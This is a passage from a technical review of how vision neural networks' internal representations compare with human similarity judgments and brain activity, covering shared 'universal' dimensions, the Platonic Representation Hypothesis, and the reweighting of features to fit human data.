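The corrected scores of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the factorization on the same model from different random starting points, the typical agreement was 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions reached only about 64% of what the method could detect. "Shared" and "model-specific" therefore label the two ends of a continuous scale, and most models had dimensions near both ends. The ranking of models by average universality changed little when the researchers used only a random fifth of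 the models (correlation 0.97) or replaced the THINGS photographs with ObjectNet, a set of cluttered scenes taken from unusual viewpoints (0.81).

### What the shared dimensions contain

To find out what the dimensions represent, the researchers picked 1,059 representative ones and showed crowd workers the 64 photographs with the highest values on each. The workers judged whether the photographs had in common a kind of object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions and only 4% of the most shared. For 80% of the most shared dimensions, the photographs had a kind of object or concept in common, whether or not they also looked alike. The proportion of dimensions whose photographs had only a visual appearance in common was about the same at every level of sharing.

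The category labels of THINGS support the same conclusion without human raters. In the most shared tenth of the dimensions, about 78% of the variation in values lay between object categories, so photographs of the same kind of object had similar values. In the least shared tenth, about 71% of the variation lay within categories, where it could reflect viewpoint, colour or texture. A dimension that gives all photographs of bicycles similar values is useful for recognizing bicycles, so classification plausibly depends on the shared dimensions. However, a classifier could get the same information by combining many model-specific dimensions that are each hard to interpret.

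*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, applied a similar decomposition to a small set of networks and found mostly visual rather than conceptual dimensions. This is compatible with the later study's result if conceptual dimensions are a minority in each network but recur across networks more often than the others. The match is imperfect, though, because raters in the later study found most of the least shared dimensions uninterpretable rather than visual.

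Mahner and colleagues measured how much structure each model shares with others by averaging the universality scores of its 50 dimensions. Architecture had no significant effect on this average among 64 networks trained to classify ImageNet, and training on ImageNet-21K instead of the standard 1,000 classes did not raise it. They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality.

That conclusion is fair for ordinary image classifiers but understates the effect of the training task. The sample includes 25 networks from the Taskonomy project, which trained the same ResNet-50 design on the same images for tasks such as removing noise, estimating depth and recognizing objects. Groups of these networks averaged between 0.05 and 0.12 on universality, compared with a median of 0.22 for all models, and those trained to recognize objects or scenes scored highest. Training images can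 matter too, at least in extreme cases. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks of the same kind trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106. Models therefore seem to need a reasonably broad set of images and a task that rewards telling kinds of things apart to arrive at the shared dimensions.

### Agreement with people and monkeys

Models with more universal dimensions agreed more with people. Across the 162 models, average universality correlated at 0.76 with odd-one-out accuracy on the THINGS triplets. The researchers computed this accuracy from the 50-dimensional descriptions of the images, not from the original representations. Average universality also correlated at 0.74 with how well a model's dimensions predicted neural activity in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. Both correlations persisted after the researchers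 corrected for how closely each model's dimensions followed the object categories, so the agreement doesn't come only from models and people sorting objects into the same categories.

A correlation across models could have other causes, so Mahner and colleagues also compared dimensions within each model. They split them into the 25 most universal and the 25 least universal and computed odd-one-out accuracy from each half. The more universal half agreed with people on 42% of triplets on average, and the less universal half on 37%. Chance is 33%, so the more universal half exceeded it by more than twice as much. The more universal half also predicted the macaque recordings better.

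These results support the prediction that shared dimensions are more human-like, but 42% is a low score. It is about a quarter of the way from chance to the noise ceiling, and AlexNet's full representation reached 50.5% in Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparison. The score is low partly because the average includes models with little shared structure. The split used each model's own median, so the "universal" half of a noise-removal network contains only its least unusual dimensions. The same networks may also inflate the correlation of 0.76. If networks trained on narrow tasks score low on both universality and human likeness, they will produce a strong correlation across the whole sample even if the relation is weaker among good classifiers.

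Nine models that other researchers had trained further on human similarity judgments provide better evidence of a causal link. In eight of the nine, this training raised universality and agreement with people and with macaque cortex. Making a model more human-like thus tends to make it more like other models, as we would expect if the human-like part of a model is also the part that models share.

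Studies of human brain activity support this. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions from three sets of trained networks: 20 copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 networks with different architectures, and nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks. The dimensions were principal components, which are independent directions of variation in a layer, ordered from most to least variance. Chen and Bonner scored each component by how well a regression could predict it from the activity of each other network in the set, and took the median. They then tried to predict the same components from eight people's fMRI responses to 872 photographs of natural scenes.

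Most components did not recur across models, even among the 20 copies of a single design. The minority that did were also the ones that brain activity predicted best, and the correlation between recurrence and brain predictability was 0.61 to 0.68 in the three sets. High-variance components may be easier to predict from anything, but the correlation was still 0.29 to 0.40 after correcting for each component's rank by variance. Mahner and colleagues also cite *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (Hosseini, Casto and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that shared structure matches human visual cortex more closely than model-specific structure does.

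However, a dimension isn't necessarily human-like just because many networks share it. Untrained networks also share dimensions, because natural images have regularities that survive random filtering, but Chen and Bonner found that these dimensions resembled brain activity much less than those shared by trained networks. They also point out that if many networks were trained to count red pixels, the count would be universal among them. Researchers built the models in all these studies to recognize things that matter to people, and many of the models learned from the same images and labels. Some of what the models share with people may therefore reflect the choice of tasks and images.

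### Whether model-specific dimensions lower the scores

The explanation also requires model-specific structure to carry enough weight in the distances between images to lower alignment scores. Mahner and colleagues measured each dimension's weight by deleting it and checking how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the table of similarities. This weight was almost unrelated to universality, with a correlation of 0.01 over all dimensions and a median correlation of 0.08 within a model. Model-specific dimensions therefore contribute about as much to a model's arrangement of images as shared ones do.

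Two other studies found that shared dimensions account for more of the models' activity. In Chen and Bonner's networks, the most universal components tended to be among those with the highest variance. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary of 6,144 visual concepts to describe the activity of three vision models at once. Concepts that were more often active in all three models for the same part of an image tended to contribute more to reconstructing the models' activity (correlation of 0.63).

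The methods probably account for the difference. A principal component analysis keeps every component, including thousands with hardly any variance, which are mostly idiosyncratic. The 50 dimensions of Mahner and colleagues are only those that matter most for a model's similarities, and the less important of these may be shared just as much as the others. In the study of the three models, some of the correlation is built into the measures, because a concept that is active more often tends to have both more joint activations and a larger average contribution. The figure from Mahner and colleagues is the most relevant to the odd-one-out score, because it describes weight in a table of similarities between objects.

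So model-specific dimensions have enough weight to lower the scores, but the most direct test suggests that they don't lower brain scores much. Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its ten or even five most universal components and repeated the RSA with visual cortex. The scores rose only slightly, whereas they should have risen clearly if the model-specific dimensions had been obscuring a close resemblance to the brain, since nearly all of those dimensions were removed. Scores also differed substantially between the networks in each set, and Chen and Bonner note that networks may learn the universal dimensions to different extents and with different quality.

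Human vision can't be described by a handful of dimensions. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analysed fMRI responses to natural scenes and found a consistent pattern of variation across four orders of magnitude of dimensions. RSA depends mostly on the dimensions with the highest variance, so it can give nearly the same score to a complete representation and a drastically reduced one.

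This probably means the third premise needs amending. Alignment scores can differ because models contain different extra structure, as in the toy example, but also because they give different weight to the structure they share. A classifier could compensate for either difference. The odd-one-out score may behave differently from the brain scores. It would help to compute it from each model's full set of dimensions and again from the shared ones alone, to see whether the scores rise and become more similar across models. Mahner and colleagues compared the shared half only with the model-specific half.

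### Whether models converge as they improve

The shared-structure explanation is that accurate models have something in common. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a bolder claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that models become more alike as they become more capable, converging on a common statistical description of the world whether they learn from images or from text. They see brains as part of the same trend, because brains and machines both have to extract the structure in images, text and sounds. If they are right, more accurate vision models should have more human-like structure.

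Much of the evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models on captioned images. A common measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the ten images closest to a given image in the vision model and the ten captions closest to that image's caption in the language model. The score is the share of those ten images whose captions are among the ten captions. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the models' whole tables of similarities, somewhat as RSA does. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models.

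Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of this growth is an artefact of model size. The expected CKA between two unrelated representations with $d$ numbers per image, measured on $n$ images, grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$. Larger models usually have longer representations, so the scores they would get by chance are higher. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which raises larger models' scores further. The nearest-neighbour measure has a chance level of only $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 images.

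Their remedy is to shuffle the images many times, repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers, and find the score $\tau$ that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

for a measure whose maximum is 1. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.20. In 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration cut the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

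The shared-structure explanation would fit well if vision models agreed with each other only about which images are close neighbours. A classifier can do well if an image's nearest neighbours mostly belong to its own class, wherever that class lies relative to others. Odd-one-out accuracy and RSA depend mostly on comparisons between categories, so such models could be equally accurate and still get different alignment scores.

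But models seem to agree on more than local structure. The shared dimensions in the THINGS study include broad groupings such as animals and food. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, also found agreement over longer distances. They rescaled each model's representation so that all directions had equal variance, rotated one model's representation onto another's, and compared the directions between pairs of concepts, such as from "cat" to "dog". Between vision models, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with nearly zero for untrained networks. The positions of the concepts agreed less well, at 0.41. The rescaling removes differences in how much weight models give to each direction, so the result is consistent with models that share directions but weight them differently.

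Critics have also questioned whether the calibration is too severe. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the trend in CKA can disappear because the calibration applies to a maximum over layers, so it remains open whether global structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that nearest-neighbour measures and CKA differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so a difference between their results can't simply be read as a difference between local and global structure.

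Earlier in 2026, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues) reported that the original trend did not hold for newer language models. In November 2026, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues) re-examined the question by comparing 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3, and found that the answer depended on the captions. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, a language model's score on a test of general knowledge correlated at 0.46 with its agreement with DINOv3. With careful human-written descriptions, the correlation was 0.66, and it remained 0.59 after another model had shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test had no significant relation to agreement, so even here the trend covers only some abilities.

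Herbst and colleagues also compared two vision models with each other. On the Wikipedia images, the models' best-matching layers shared about 54% of their nearest neighbours, whereas the best match between a vision model and a language model was 14%. The two vision models appear to be successive versions of the DINO series, so the 54% figure may be unusually high, but it suggests that vision models share a lot of local structure.

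None of these trends with capability shows whether better vision models share more with each other, because the capability measured is the language model's. The evidence within vision is mixed. Shang and colleagues found that agreement on directions increased with model size, while Mahner and colleagues found no relation between universality and either the number of parameters (correlation 0.08) or ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). The shared-structure explanation doesn't require models to converge as they improve. It requires only that accurate models all have enough of the common structure, but it then needs a threshold for how much is enough.

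### What the null relation to accuracy allows

The correlation of −0.04 comes from the 101 models with available ImageNet accuracy. If these models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.23 to 0.16, which rules out a strong relation in this sample. Like the alignment scores, average universality therefore correlates with human likeness but not with accuracy.

Shared structure may still be useful for classification, because average universality measures the proportion of a model's structure that other models share, not whether the model has the particular dimensions that a classifier needs. Suppose one model has 10 dimensions with a universality of 0.5 and 40 with 0.05, for an average of 0.14. Another has 30 with 0.5 and 20 with 0.05, for an average of 0.32. If classification requires only the 10 high-universality dimensions that both models have, they could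 be equally accurate despite their very different averages.

Shared structure might be necessary for accuracy only up to a threshold. Accuracy would rise as a model acquired the shared dimensions, but once it had enough of them, further gains would come from elsewhere. Nearly all published classifiers would lie above the threshold, so their accuracy would be unrelated to universality. There would also be no relation between accuracy and universality if shared structure were irrelevant to accuracy. Models would then acquire it because natural images and common training methods favour it, but their classifiers could work just as well with other dimensions.

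The two accounts should lead to different predictions for the models with the least shared structure. The Taskonomy networks are consistent with a threshold, because those trained to recognize objects and scenes have more universal dimensions than those trained to remove noise. But the training task also changes much else about a network, and one that never learned to classify might classify badly for many reasons.

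Both accounts are mathematically possible. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that linear classifiers require two models to match only in the part of their representations that affects the classifiers' outputs. If the matrix $W$ contains the weights of all the classifiers, any change to a representation $x$ that leaves $Wx$ the same has no effect on those outputs. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers per image and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions can vary without affecting any class score. Two models with the same class scores could therefore differ in more than half of their dimensions. The theorem doesn't establish whether the part that affects the scores has to contain the human-like dimensions, which is an empirical question.

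An experiment could test whether accurate models rely more on shared dimensions or on model-specific ones. It would remove each set in turn, train a new classifier on what remains, and compare the losses in accuracy. No published study seems to have done this with the dimensions that Mahner and colleagues identified, or with any others that researchers have compared with human judgments. Chen and Bonner reduced networks to their universal components but tested only how similar the reduced networks were to the brain.

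Part of the study by Shang and colleagues comes closest to such an experiment in vision. They aligned the representations of several models and ranked directions by how consistently the models responded along them to the same inputs. They then trained linear classifiers on ImageNet using either the most shared directions or an equal number of the least shared ones. The most shared directions gave higher accuracy, and a small set of the least shared ones gave low accuracy. This supports the second premise and is hard to reconcile with the idea that any set of dimensions will do.

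Shang and colleagues' experiment is not decisive, because keeping only a few directions doesn't show what happens when those directions are removed. Many directions may carry the same information about object classes, so a small shared set can be sufficient for good accuracy without being necessary for it. As the set of least shared directions grew, its accuracy approached that of the full representation. The speed of this recovery matters because if a classifier regains nearly all of its accuracy while the most shared directions are still missing, the model doesn't need them. Shang and colleagues also leave open whether their shared directions match human representations, so these directions may not be the same structure that predicts odd-one-out choices.

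*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports an actual removal experiment in language models. Switching off neurons that recur across separately trained versions of GPT-2 harmed text prediction much more than switching off other neurons, which often had a negligible effect. This makes the same result in vision only somewhat more likely, because the language model had no chance to learn to use the remaining neurons differently, whereas the explanation for vision models concerns what a newly trained classifier could do.

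Removing shared dimensions from a vision model would probably harm classification even if their being shared had nothing to do with it, because these dimensions tend to separate object categories. A fair experiment would compare them with model-specific dimensions that separate categories equally well and carry as much variance. Each of Mahner and colleagues' dimensions is a list of values for particular photographs rather than a direction in the model's own representation, so researchers would first have to estimate which part of the representation produces it. They could then remove that part and measure odd-one-out accuracy and classification accuracy on the same altered models. The shared-structure explanation would have strong support if removing shared dimensions lowered both accuracies while removing matched model-specific ones lowered neither. If classification recovered after retraining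 but odd-one-out accuracy did not, human-like structure would be something that accurate models usually have but don't need.

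## Why models can classify alike and arrange images differently

A model can have every dimension that people use and still get a low alignment score. A classifier can make up for dimensions that vary too much or too little, but alignment scores use the distances between images without correcting them. The effect can be large, as in the toy model with two numbers per image, where the dog, cat and truck lie at (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). If training had instead produced this model with the first number divided by four, the points would be (0.5, 1), (0.5, −1) and (−0.5, 1). Multiplying the first weight of every class by four gives (4, 1) for "dog", (4, −1) for "cat" and (−4, 0) for "truck". The dog then still scores 3, 1 and −2, and the scores of the cat and truck and all the labels also stay the same.

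The similarities do change. Each vector now has length √1.25, so the similarity is (0.25 − 1)/1.25 = −0.6 for the dog and the cat, (−0.25 + 1)/1.25 = 0.6 for the dog and the truck, and −1 for the cat and the truck. The dog is now most similar to the truck, so the cat is the odd one out. With the human ratings from the earlier RSA example, the Spearman correlation also drops from 0.5 to −0.5.

This works for any linear change that can be reversed. If a matrix $A$ turns each representation $x$ into $Ax$, a linear read-out (a classifier or any other linear map applied to the representation) can use the weights $A^{-\top}w_c$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse of $A$, and get the same scores as before:

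$$(A^{-\top}w_c)\cdot(Ax) = w_c\cdot x$$

The dot product of two images has no such adjustable part. It becomes

$$(Ax_i)\cdot(Ax_j) = x_i^\top A^\top A\,x_j,$$

so it depends on $A^\top A$. Cosine similarities are sure to stay the same only if $A$ rotates or reflects the space, or rescales all of it by one factor.

The equivalence is exact only if the read-out's weights can grow freely. In the toy model, the sum of the squared weights rises from 5 to 50. Training usually penalizes large weights, so a real classifier has more difficulty using a direction with little variation, especially when there is little training data. Moderate differences in weighting should hardly affect accuracy, but extreme differences can lower it.

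### How much freedom training leaves

The toy example shows that two such models could exist, but training might always produce the same one. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much training leaves undetermined in the simplest network with an internal representation, in *Not all solutions are created equal*. The first layer, a matrix $W_1$, turns an input $x$ into the representation $h = W_1x$, and the second layer, $W_2$, turns $h$ into the output. The output depends on the layers only through their product $W_2W_1$, so many different pairs of layers give the same output.

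Let $USV^\top$ be the linear map that fits the training data best, split into two rotations, $U$ and $V^\top$, and a stretch, $S$. Every pair of layers with the lowest possible training error then contains the core

$$W_1 = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{S}\,Q^{+},$$

where $Q$ can be almost any matrix and $Q^{+}$ reverses it. The product is $USV^\top$ whatever $Q$ is, but the table of similarities between inputs contains $Q^\top Q$. The first layer can also pass on parts of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer can cancel them.

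Braun and colleagues divide the solutions according to what else they minimize:

| Solution | Kept as small as possible, besides training error | Table of similarities |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Nearly free |
| Least-squares | The overall map $W_2W_1$ | Nearly free |
| Minimum representation norm | The training representations and the second layer's weights | Fixed by the training data |
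| Minimum weight norm | The weights of both layers | Fixed by the training data |

In the last two kinds, the representations of the training inputs can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change their similarities. With the minimum weight norm, for example, $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix, so it disappears from the table.

Braun and colleagues trained a network to place items in a hierarchy, then chose a solution whose representations of the items traced the outline of an elephant. The network still did its task perfectly well, which shows how freely representations can vary when neither their norm nor the weight norm is minimized. In the solution with the minimum representation norm, items close in the hierarchy had similar representations. In the solution with the minimum weight norm, the similarities reflected both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs.

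The researchers also moved networks at random through the set of least-squares solutions and compared them using RSA. The correlations fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function, but stayed constant between minimum-norm networks. The two kinds of minimum-norm solution have different RSA tables, however, so two networks that compute the same function can fall short of a perfect RSA score even when both are tightly constrained.

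### Why only one kind of robustness fixes the arrangement

If so many solutions are equally good, something else must explain why trained networks usually have orderly representations. One candidate is that orderly representations generalize better to new data, and another is that they cope better with noise in the input. Braun and colleagues prove that neither explanation works for linear networks. New inputs and noisy inputs both pass through the two layers in turn, so the error depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. For input noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error is

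$$\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Squeezing the representation and enlarging the read-out to match has no effect on this quantity.

Noise in the weights themselves is different, because errors in one layer get multiplied by the other. An error in a read-out weight matters more when the representation is large, and an error in the first layer matters more when the read-out weights are large. With the noise in the two layers suitably scaled, the expected error grows with

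$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2,$$

where $X$ contains the training inputs. Only the solutions with minimum representation norm make this sum as small as possible, and their similarities are fixed.

In the toy model, the original vectors contribute 15 to the sum and the read-out weights 5, for a total of 20. Dividing the first number by four changes these contributions to 3.75 and 50, for a total of 53.75. The lowest total for any linear change that keeps all the scores is about 16.7, and in that version the truck is again the odd one out. Small errors in the weights would therefore do much more damage to the arrangement that made the cat the odd one out.

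Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may resemble each other because both favour these robust solutions, brains because synapses fluctuate and networks because many training methods keep weights small. However, robustness to noise in the weights ties the representation to the task, which needn't bring it closer to human judgment. In their hierarchy experiment, the training targets contained the hierarchy. ImageNet's labels contain none, since the target for a dog is equally far from the targets for a cat and a truck. If a network of this kind fitted such labels perfectly with the minimum representation norm, the formula would give images from different classes a similarity of zero, however related the classes were. Any human-like grouping of classes in a real classifier must therefore come from something else, such as visual resemblance between their members or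 the network's inability to fit the labels perfectly.

### How far this carries over to real networks

Real vision models apply nonlinear functions between their layers, and nobody has fully described which of their solutions perform equally well. The argument about read-outs still holds for a deep network's last representation, because the classifier after it is linear. But the network might not be able to produce the transformed representation without an additional linear step. Most units in modern networks pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, which rules out many linear changes inside the network.

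Braun and colleagues tested how much a network's hidden activity can change while its labels stay the same. They used small nonlinear networks that recognized handwritten digits, each with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They reshaped the hidden activity for 1,024 training images until it resembled a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted label of every training image the same. Hidden activity can therefore change a lot without affecting those labels, although the altered network could still label new images differently.

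They also made changes that leave the output exactly the same for every image, such as doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, adding units whose outgoing weights are zero, or duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Combining such changes was enough to make the table of similarities unrelated to the task. As in the linear case, the changes didn't affect test error or sensitivity to input noise, but they made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights. Duplicated units were affected less than the others because their errors partly averaged out.

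*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the theory to wider networks. Networks that compute the same function can differ in how similar they are to a fixed reference, such as brain recordings. The paper shows that the range of possible similarity scores grows with width until it reaches a limit. Under certain conditions, this limit doesn't depend on the function, so two wide networks that compute entirely different functions could have the same best and worst possible scores.

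These results show what is possible, but published vision models may differ much less than the theory allows. Braun and colleagues started from networks with small initial weights, which ordinary training had already given orderly representations, and then disrupted them by hand. Still, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found the expected asymmetry in trained networks. Networks with nearly identical representations almost always had similar accuracy, but those with similar accuracy often had quite different representations.

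### Correcting the weights with human judgments

If accurate models contain human-like structure but weight it differently, a linear transformation should be able to correct the weights. Researchers can learn such a transformation from some human judgments and test it on others. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, did this with the simplest version, one weight for each number in the representation:

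$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k\,x_{ik}\,x_{jk}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the predicted similarity of images $i$ and $j$, and $x_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of image $i$. The researchers gathered six sets of 120 photographs. Five sets each covered a single domain, such as fruits, and one was mixed. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within each set from 0 to 10, and every pair received ten ratings. The table shows the share of variance in the ratings that the best network, VGG, explained.

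| Images | Unweighted | Reweighted, new images | Reweighted, new pairs | Reliability of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Reweighting raised the average on new pairs from 0.37 to 0.68, but the images in those pairs had also appeared in other pairs during fitting. When the test images were entirely new, the average was 0.49. That is still a clear improvement, and it is a better measure of what the network already contained.

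The weights also depended on the domain. Weights learned on one set explained between 2% and 41% of the variance in another, which was worse than using no weights. Peterson and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of images in each set, which gives little information about features that matter in other sets. When they learned weights from five sets and tested them on the sixth, the share rose to between 53% and 63%. The 63% for fruits is higher than the reliability of the fruit ratings themselves, so these figures deserve some caution.

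A second experiment tested the weights on a different behaviour. Peterson and colleagues sorted new photographs into groups using either the original or the reweighted similarities, then asked 2,880 people to learn the groups by trial and error. Some groups were based on older, hand-designed image features instead of VGG. Reweighting made the VGG groups easier to learn but made the groups based on hand-designed features harder, so the benefit depended on what the representation contained.

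Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) point out in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* that weighting each number separately is an arbitrary restriction. A read-out can undo a rotation of the representation, so nothing in the training of a classifier makes its individual axes psychologically meaningful. They therefore allowed transformations that mix the numbers. Their data were 112,784 judgments of which of two photographed birds looked more like a third. The original VGG-16 representation predicted 67.8% of the choices. Separate weights for each number raised this to 78.0%, and the most flexible transformation raised it to 90.3%.

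The 90.3% needs two qualifications. It comes from new comparisons of birds already used to fit the model, and accuracy was lower for new photographs. The best version also allowed bird A's similarity to bird B to differ from B's similarity to A. Psychologists have long observed such asymmetries in people, but no single rearrangement of the images can produce them. Attarian and colleagues in effect applied one transformation to the bird in question and a different one to the birds it was compared with.

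### What reweighting does to the mismatch

The largest test of reweighting is by Muttenthaler and colleagues. They learned a full linear transformation for each network from the THINGS triplets and tested it on triplets of objects that hadn't appeared in the fitting. Some of the results were:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy, original | Odd-one-out accuracy, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
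| Vision transformer, giant | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| CLIP, large vision transformer | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50 with cosine softmax | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| VGG-13 | 69.9% | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| SwAV | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| Vision transformer, large | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |

CLIP gained 14 points and AlexNet only three, so CLIP went from below AlexNet to well above it. CLIP's low original score therefore came mostly from its weighting, whereas AlexNet seems to lack much of the structure needed to agree with people more often. The best models, trained with captions or on billions of labelled images, reached 60% to 61.5%. VICE, a model fitted directly to the human choices, reached about 64%, and the noise ceiling is about 67%. However, VICE has an advantage because it can only make predictions for images that were used to fit it.

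Muttenthaler and colleagues also applied the transformations, unchanged, to the two sets of photographs that people had arranged on a screen, and the RSA correlations rose substantially. The people, photographs and task all differed from those in the triplet experiment, so the transformations can't have captured only the peculiarities of that experiment.

Reweighting also reduced some of the differences between networks with different training objectives. A ResNet-50 with cosine softmax originally scored 5.2 points higher than one trained with a penalty on large class scores, although both were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. After reweighting, the gap was 2.5 points, so about half of the original gap came from differences in weighting. This isn't true of every objective. A similarly accurate ResNet-50 trained to minimize squared error reached only 49.9% even after reweighting.

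But reweighting hardly changed the relation with accuracy. Across all networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy rose from 0.099 to 0.222, which still accounts for only about 5% of the variation. After reweighting, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 75.9% accuracy had an alignment score of 48.7%, while a CLIP model with 76.1% accuracy scored 60.5%. If accurate models differed from people only in their weighting, reweighting should have brought these two scores much closer.

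### Which human concepts are hard to recover

To find out what the transformations couldn't recover, Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE's 45 dimensions, many of which correspond to concepts such as food or vehicles. They kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, so that a perfect score was possible, and sorted them by the dimension that best explained why two of the objects belonged together.

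Models represented food and animals well, but did worse on objects related to sports or royalty. Networks trained only on ImageNet did worst on these. The image-text models and the giant vision transformer did much better than all the others on sports. A likely reason is that people group balls, rackets and skates by their use, even though they look little alike, and captioned photographs contain more information about use than ImageNet's labels do.

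The researchers also used linear transformations of the models' representations to predict each VICE dimension. For most models, these predictions explained more than 70% of the variance in the dimensions that matter most to people's choices. The fit worsened as the dimensions became less important.

The image-text models also had low original scores for a different reason than the ImageNet models did. On triplets where VICE predicted that people would nearly all agree, the original representations of ImageNet models were wrong between 10% and 30% of the time, while CLIP and the giant vision transformer made almost no errors. CLIP's low overall score must therefore come from triplets where people are less sure. These are also the triplets where small changes in weighting can most easily change the answer.

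### Whether fitting creates the likeness

A full transformation of a representation with 2,048 numbers has more than four million adjustable values. With that many, the transformation itself might learn to imitate people, using the model's representation only as input.

Testing on new images would reveal whether a transformation had only memorized the judgments it was fitted to. When Peterson and colleagues scrambled the features before fitting, the transformed features never explained more than 1% of the variance. These checks show that the models contain usable information, but a large collection of random image filters might contain it too.

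*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) tested that possibility by comparing nine networks with 24 people's fMRI responses to 62 images, in the part of the brain that represents objects. The study used trained and randomly weighted versions of the networks, and reweighted the features of both in the same way to fit the brain data. In tests on new images and new people, reweighting raised the share of explainable variance that the networks captured from 0.12 to 0.21 in the untrained versions and from about 0.2 to 0.48 in the trained ones. Reweighting does create some apparent likeness, because even the random networks improved, but it helped much more when training had already produced suitable features, a situation Storrs and colleagues describe as having "the right features in the wrong proportions".

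They also found that the networks differed less from one another after fitting, and that no two networks then differed more than individual people do. This could mean that all the networks had learned the same thing, or that the fitting had erased differences that matter.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, examined this problem with simulated experiments in which they knew which model had produced the answers. They took 20 vision models of different designs and fitted a full linear transformation for each to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS. They then adjusted the randomness of each fitted model's answers to match the disagreement among people. One model at a time generated answers to new triplets in place of the human participants. They then fitted all 20 models, including the one that had generated the answers, from scratch to some of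 those answers and tested each on triplets of new images. If the method works, the model that generated the answers should predict them best.

Avitan and Golan ran 600 such simulations for each of 18 dataset sizes. With a few thousand triplets, they identified the right model less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With 100,000 triplets they identified it less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. When they added ten more models, the rate levelled off at about 70%. Identifying the kind of training the right model had received (labels, unlabelled images or captions) was hardly easier, and they did so in only 73.7% of cases.

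The errors were systematic, and one CLIP model often predicted the answers best even when another model had produced them. Models whose arrangement of images changed most during the fit to human choices were the hardest to identify as the source of their own answers, because other models could predict those answers more easily. Unequal numbers of adjustable values didn't cause the errors. When the researchers reduced every representation to 500 dimensions, the right model wasn't identified more often.

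The models' tables of distances typically had correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 with one another before the models were fitted to human judgments, and were much more alike afterward. Fitting less flexible transformations preserved more of the differences and made the right model easier to identify, but it also made the models worse at predicting human judgments. Avitan and Golan conclude that researchers have to trade one goal off against the other.

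These simulations are a strong argument against ranking models by small differences in reweighted scores. The one-and-a-half-point range among Muttenthaler and colleagues' best models probably doesn't show which is most like people. The problem is worse with real data, because none of the candidate models is the human visual system. But the simulations don't show that fitting makes every model humanlike. In the fits to real human choices, the reweighted scores of the 20 models still ranged from 50.7% to 59.6%, a gap far larger than the differences the simulations call into question.

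### How much of the mismatch is a matter of weighting

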